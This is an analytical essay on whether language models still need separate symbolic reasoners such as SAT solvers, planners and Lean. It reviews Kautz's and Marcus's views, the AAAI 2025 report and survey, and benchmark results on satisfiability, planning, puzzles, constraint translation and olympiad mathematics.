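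Whether the models understand anything is harder to settle. Kautz quotes a 2022 statement by Marcus that even the most advanced systems "do not possess consciousness or genuine understanding". He spends more than a page on consciousness but says much less about understanding, which he treats as something a language model does quickly and well when it reads a sentence. He thinks mistakes a human wouldn't make show only that a model lacks human understanding. Marcus expects a system that understands to answer reliably, even about unfamiliar cases. By that standard, a fluent model has not understood a familiar problem if it fails when the problem changes slightly.

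### Kautz on trust and factual errors

Kautz wrote much more cautiously in *Future of AI Research*, a report that AAAI (2025) published. A panel of 24 researchers wrote it, led by Francesca Rossi of IBM, then the society's president. Kautz chaired the chapter on factuality and trustworthiness, which doesn't discuss consciousness. It describes factuality as "far from solved". On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, even the strongest OpenAI and Anthropic models got fewer than half right in December 2024.

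The chapter explains that a language model rebuilds memories from scattered pieces of information rather than looking them up in a fixed store, so it can produce false statements. The remedies include training the model further on documents about the subject, having it answer from documents retrieved by a search, and giving it tools for checking facts. In one newer approach, a symbolic reasoning program checks the model's answers against explicit rules and rejects those that break them. Kautz's puzzle trial used symbolic reasoning to find answers rather than to screen them.

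None of this contradicts "Tools Are All You Need", where Kautz had already said models were unreliable without help. Marcus could agree with most of it. Their outlooks differ more clearly in what Kautz told a journalist after the report came out. According to Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI*, he thought most of the public and most scientists, including AI researchers, underestimated the best systems. He said their perception "lags about a year or two behind the technology".

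Rodney Brooks, the roboticist who chaired the chapter on how people perceive AI, told Gizmodo almost the opposite: in much of the public discussion, people were too ready to believe the hype. In the survey for the report, 79% of respondents said that public perceptions of AI's capabilities did not match reality, but this result alone does not support one man's view over the other's.

Kautz also predicted that cooperating teams of AI agents would replace single agents and continually check each other's facts. This would help catch false premises, which a SAT solver cannot detect. However, agents that learned from the same text may make the same factual errors, so their agreement would not prove that a claim is true.

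He later discussed the chapter's subject in a video panel with Rossi, Oren Etzioni of the University of Washington and Kush Varshney of IBM. Smith's *AAAI presidential panel* (2026) announced the video on 14 July 2026, but the discussion may be considerably older. Underline's *The Future of AI Research* (2025), a page for the video series, dates it 17 November 2025, though that may not be the recording date, since another panel in the series has the same date. The announced topics closely follow the chapter: why false outputs are so hard to prevent, what trustworthiness involves beyond accuracy, and which remedies work.

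### Where the two stand among AI researchers

The AAAI survey gives some idea of how common each man's views were. Of the 475 respondents, 67% were mainly affiliated with a university and 19% worked in corporate research. About a fifth were students, and just over half were in North America. Just over 55%, or about 260 people, chose to answer the questions on reasoning. Of these, 61.8% thought that at least half of the techniques in a system with human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic.

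Both men therefore agreed with the majority that symbolic methods are needed. But most respondents said that reasoning was relevant to their own research, so they may have valued symbolic methods more than AI researchers in general do. The meaning of "half" is also unclear. In Kautz's trial, Kissat did all the searching and GPT-4 did everything else, and one could put the symbolic share of that system at almost any figure. Only 23.7% of respondents said that a process must use a formal system and a solver to count as reasoning.

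Respondents' views on current methods were closer to Marcus's. Gizmodo reported that 76% did not think scaling up current approaches would be enough for artificial general intelligence, or human-level AI. Kautz could agree if scaling up meant only building larger networks. But commercial chatbots already used tools when he wrote his paper, so any of the 76% who counted tools among current approaches were also rejecting his claim. When asked how to make AI more factual, 73% of respondents rated research on new network architectures as important or very important, and 70% said the same of external fact-checking tools.

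## Do current models still need a separate reasoner?

The best language models now solve many planning and logic problems on their own, including some that specialized programs fail on. But they become less reliable as problems require more search, and they use far more computation than a solver. Whether Kautz was right to want a separate reasoner depends on the size of the problem and how much a wrong answer matters.

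### Three ways to solve a hard problem

A language model can answer a hard question directly, or it can first write out intermediate steps, which it uses as input as it continues. It can also call an outside program, such as a SAT solver or a Python interpreter.

When a model answers directly, all the computation happens inside the network's vectors, so direct answers are the best test of what Kautz said in 2020. If a model solved large satisfiability problems this way, it would show that vectors can support fast search, which he thought they could not do.

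Success with written reasoning is harder to interpret. It counts against the Neuro[Symbolic] design, since the network succeeds without a separate reasoner. But it is also consistent with Kautz's argument that slow thinking needs discrete symbols, because the network reasons by writing symbols such as "x4 is true".

A model's success with an outside program supports the design if the model does worse without that program. Success with a SAT solver is better evidence than success with a Python interpreter.

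### Satisfiability

Researchers often test models on 3-SAT. A 3-SAT formula is a list of conditions called clauses. Each clause names three variables and a true-or-false value for each, and at least one of the three must have the value named. A random formula with few clauses per variable almost always has a solution, while one with many almost never does. The chance of a solution falls steeply through 50% at about 4.27 clauses per variable, a change called a phase transition. The hardest formulas are near this point, because solutions are scarce there and a solver must search for a long time before it reaches a contradiction.

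Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2025), in *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?*, tested models on formulas from both sides of the transition, each with at most 10 variables. In the main version, they presented each formula as a restaurant order that had to suit every diner's likes and dislikes. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 did well on easy formulas but got only about 10% right in the hard region. Ten variables allow 1,024 combinations, so a simple program could try them all.

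DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, did better on the hard formulas than the other four models did on the easy ones. Its written reasoning contained the basic moves of a SAT solver, including backtracking when it reached a contradiction. The model also made mistakes that a solver would not, such as overlooking one clause out of 48 or giving up with branches still unexplored.

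Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, tested models on larger formulas. They found that many models answer "satisfiable" almost every time, which can earn a high score if most of the formulas have solutions. So they built pairs of formulas, one with a solution and one without, that differ by one small edit. They gave credit only when a model judged both correctly, which random guessing would do 25% of the time.

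GPT-5 scored 79% on pairs with 25 variables and 35% on pairs with 50, where only about a fifth of its runs finished in time. The 35% must exclude the unfinished runs, since counting them as failures would limit the score to about 20%. GPT-5 still did well with 50 variables on 2-SAT, an easier problem with two variables per clause, which suggests that it struggled more with the amount of search than with the number of variables.

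More computation seems to help. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5 Pro, a more expensive version of GPT-5, solved every satisfiability problem up to the sixth level of difficulty, while most other models began to fail at the third.

Newer models have replaced all of these and probably do better, but they would still have to improve a lot to match SAT solvers, which routinely handle thousands of variables. Kautz's claim about speed still holds for satisfiability, the problem he knew best.

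### Planning

Language models have done much better at planning, which is also one of Kautz's specialities. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp compared them with classical planners, which are programs that search for a sequence of actions leading from a starting point to a goal. They have since updated the paper to include Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model from February 2026.

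The researchers generated 360 new tasks in eight domains from a 2023 planning competition, including stacking blocks, running lifts and delivering packages. Some tasks had as many as 477 blocks and needed more than 1,000 steps. The models had no tools, and a separate program checked every plan. Each planner had 30 minutes per task and 8 gigabytes of memory. In a second version of the test, the researchers replaced every name with a random string, so a model could not rely on the meaning of words such as "truck".

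| System | Solved with normal names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Although the random names did not fully disguise the tasks, memory of familiar puzzles explains little of Gemini 3.1 Pro's score. Its written reasoning shows that it often recognized four of the eight domains from their structure, so it may have drawn on similar tasks in its training data. But it never recognized the other four, and there it solved only seven fewer tasks than before the renaming.

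In 2024, Kautz argued for tools partly because language models planned so badly by themselves. Two years later, a model working alone matched the best planners on these planning tasks, which is strong evidence against the need for a separate reasoner.

The model and the planners were good at different things, though. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 44 of the 45 tasks about making sandwiches, while Scorpion Maidu solved 23. On the 45 tasks about planetary rovers, Gemini solved 16 and Scorpion Maidu solved 31. Using the better of the two in each domain would have solved 279 tasks, 34 more than Gemini alone. A model that called the planner at the right times could have solved most of those extra tasks.

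Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, are more pessimistic about written reasoning. They tested 12 models on puzzles that involve rearranging items into a target order using a fixed set of moves. The models got 76–94% right with tools, compared with 17–42% by written reasoning alone. Without tools, accuracy fell below half at between 19 and 31 moves, depending on the model.

They explain this by supposing that the chance of a mistake rises at each step, as the model finds it harder to pick out the current state from a growing text. If the chance of error at step *i* is ε₀ + *ci*, the chance of completing *m* steps without a mistake is at most about

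exp(−*m*ε₀ − *cm*(*m* + 1)/2).

For GPT-4o, they set ε₀ at 2% and *c* at 0.1 percentage points. The formula then gives 78% for 10 steps, 34% for 30 and 10% for 50, close to what they observed. But they had fitted ε₀ and *c* to the model's results, so the match does not confirm the explanation.

Guo and colleagues think the limit comes from the network's design, and training on ideal solutions improved accuracy by less than 3 percentage points. This is hard to reconcile with Corrêa and colleagues' results, in which models produced valid plans of more than 200 steps. The type of task may explain some of the difference. When rearranging blocks, for example, Gemini often put them all on the table and built the stacks from scratch, which takes many steps but makes it easy to keep track of what comes next.

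### The "Illusion of Thinking" dispute

The best-known argument over written reasoning began with the Apple study that Marcus cites. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave models four kinds of puzzle in steadily increasing sizes. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with *n* disks takes at least 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 moves.

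Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, all since superseded, did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy collapsed to almost zero on large ones. They also wrote less reasoning on the hardest puzzles, although they could have written more. According to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), the reported collapse on the Tower of Hanoi occurred at about eight disks.

Critics blamed the test. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, argued that its restrictions, such as the lack of tools, had confounded the result. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) describes a small trial in which models wrote a program to solve the puzzle for 15 disks, instead of listing the moves, and did so with very high accuracy.

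The critics are right about the largest puzzles. Fifteen disks take 32,767 moves, and Apple's limit of about 64,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) left fewer than two tokens per move. But eight disks take only 255 moves, which fit easily, so the limit cannot explain why the models began to fail at that size.

In *Thinking Isn't an Illusion*, Song, Yue and Zhang (2025) ran a more informative test. DeepSeek-R1 solved the Tower of Hanoi with seven disks in all five attempts, but never with nine. When R1 wrote a Python program and a computer ran it, the program solved the puzzle every time, even with 13 disks. When R1 had to trace its program in writing, it again failed every time with nine. R1 could evidently produce a correct method but could not carry it out accurately for hundreds of steps.

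This supports Kautz's view that a network benefits from a helper that computes exactly, but it has little to do with search. A simple rule determines every move in the Tower of Hanoi, so the computer only had to follow instructions.

Results on the other puzzles were mixed. With Python, R1 solved every block-stacking puzzle, while DeepSeek-V3, which does not reason at length, solved only one in five. No model solved a puzzle about swapping red and blue checkers, even with Python and only three checkers of each colour. That puzzle has 140 possible arrangements, so a short program could search them all, but the models did not write one that worked.

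Song and colleagues also report that R1 solved four out of five puzzles about ferrying up to 13 pairs of people across a river. This cannot be right if they used Apple's rules, as they say they did. Apple's boat holds three people, and the puzzle then has no solution for more than five pairs.

### Does translating for a solver help?

Hazra and colleagues also had GPT-4 Turbo translate their restaurant puzzles for a SAT solver, as Kautz had with his own. Its accuracy rose to nearly 100%, even in the hard region. But the puzzles followed a fixed template, which made them easy to translate.

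Translation did worse in a test on more varied problems. *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues, 2025) tested six models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, on 100 problems of each of four types: scheduling appointments, planning trips, arranging meetings and solving logic-grid puzzles like Kautz's. The models either solved each problem themselves, wrote a Python program to solve it, or wrote constraints for Z3, a solver that handles numbers as well as true/false values.

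Models did worse writing code than solving the problem directly in 15 of the 24 combinations of model and problem type, according to the paper's abstract, or 16 by its detailed count. For models trained to reason at length, writing code was worse in 12 of 16. This contrasts with Kesseli and colleagues' result on logic puzzles. Amonkar and colleagues point out that earlier reports of large gains predate these reasoning models. A solver helps most when the model does poorly on the problem without one.

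The researchers examined 80 examples to find out why the programs gave wrong answers or none. Usually the model had stated a constraint incorrectly, such as by letting meetings run from 9 to 16 instead of 9 to 18. For Qwen3, one of the models, this accounted for 95% of such errors. Missing constraints, like the one GPT-4 left out of Kautz's ambassador puzzle, were much less common. Sometimes a model worked out the answer itself and wrote a program that only printed it, which defeats the purpose of using a solver.

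The test gave the models less help than Kautz had given in his trial. Each model saw one example of the required format but got none of the advice on encoding puzzles that Kautz had added to his prompt. However, problems outside a laboratory rarely come with such advice.

A solver was much more useful for finding the best solution. Orvalho, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Reasoning with Large Language Models via Preference-Based Maximum Satisfiability*, used problems with strict rules and weighted preferences. A maximum satisfiability (MaxSAT) solver finds an answer that obeys every rule and breaks the preferences with the least total weight. There were 100 problems of each of three types: scheduling jobs, choosing the largest group of points in a network with no two linked, and choosing sets that together cover every required item. An answer counted only if it was the best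 possible. GPT-5.5 scored as follows, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's results were similar:

| Problem | Direct answer | Written reasoning | Python without a solver | Python with a MaxSAT solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlinked points | 0% | 2% | 13% | 51% |
| Scheduling | 0% | 0% | 9% | 56% |
| Covering sets | 29% | 33% | 45% | 82% |

The solver clearly helped, but the scores for written reasoning look too low. In one scheduling problem with six jobs, GPT-5.5 put a job before another that had to come first. A person could solve this problem in a few minutes, since only one job has to miss its deadline and that job can go last. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 1% on scheduling with written reasoning, although it rivalled the best planners in Corrêa and colleagues' test. The models may have done much less reasoning in Orvalho and colleagues' test, but Orvalho and colleagues do not state how much reasoning they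 allowed.

Even with the solver, GPT-5.5's score on scheduling fell from 92% without preferences to 20% with the two hardest kinds of preferences. Most of these failures probably came from how the model encoded the problems for the solver.

### Mathematics

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a language model had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Each model solved five of the six problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, which human graders then checked. OpenAI said its model had used no tools. If so, no symbolic program found or checked its proofs.

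A year earlier, DeepMind had relied on symbolic programs to reach the silver-medal standard. People translated the problems into a formal language by hand. For most of the problems, a system called AlphaProof searched for proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

Lean was also used in January 2026, when GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, solved an open problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. GPT-5.2 Pro produced an argument in ordinary language, and Aristotle turned it into a Lean proof. Lean only checked the proof. Aristotle, however, searches through possible proof steps, with a neural network suggesting which to try, so it resembles AlphaGo more than Neuro[Symbolic].

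The Olympiad results count against the claim that a network needs a symbolic reasoner to do difficult mathematics. But an Olympiad proof depends on a good idea and takes only a few pages to write down. No language model could write out anything as long as the 200-terabyte colouring proof. When a network works with Lean, the network does much of the reasoning, but Lean supplies the guarantee of correctness that Kautz found missing in networks.

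### Answers without written steps

Kautz predicted that with practice a network would call its solver less often. The planning results fit this loosely, since models trained to reason at length now solve tasks that once required a planner. But they do so by writing out their reasoning, and if practice had made the skill fast, they could answer directly.

The test by Orvalho and colleagues gives some idea of how much the written steps matter. Llama 3.3, an older model that does no hidden reasoning, solved 44% of the covering problems without preferences when it answered directly, and 100% when it reasoned in writing first. With preferences, it solved 4% when it answered directly and 16% when it reasoned in writing first. On scheduling, it scored zero either way.

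GPT-5.5 solved 92% of the same covering problems without preferences when asked for only the answer. This might be the kind of fast skill Kautz expected, but GPT-5.5 can reason privately before it replies, so the result does not show that it solved them without intermediate steps.

### Ability, reliability and cost

Current models can do some slow thinking by themselves, but doing it reliably is harder. An outside program can help by checking the result. In the planning test, a checker rejected every invalid plan, so the models' mistakes did nothing worse than leave tasks unsolved.

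A checker of this kind cannot confirm that a problem has no solution. It can test the values a model gives to show that a formula is satisfiable, but there is no such simple test for an answer that no values work. DeepSeek-R1 wrongly classified a formula with 10 variables as unsatisfiable after a search that looked careful. A SAT solver can produce a proof of unsatisfiability that another program can check, as in the colouring problem.

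Solvers and planners also need far less computing power. The planners in Corrêa and colleagues' test used a single processor core and typically finished within seconds. DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of memory on specialized chips, and it solved fewer tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used its full limit of about 65,000 reasoning tokens on a single task.

Having a model write code for a solver spares it only some of the reasoning. Amonkar and colleagues found that models usually wrote less reasoning when translating a problem than when solving it. But more than half of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning samples during translation consisted mainly of attempts to solve the problem rather than translate it for the solver.
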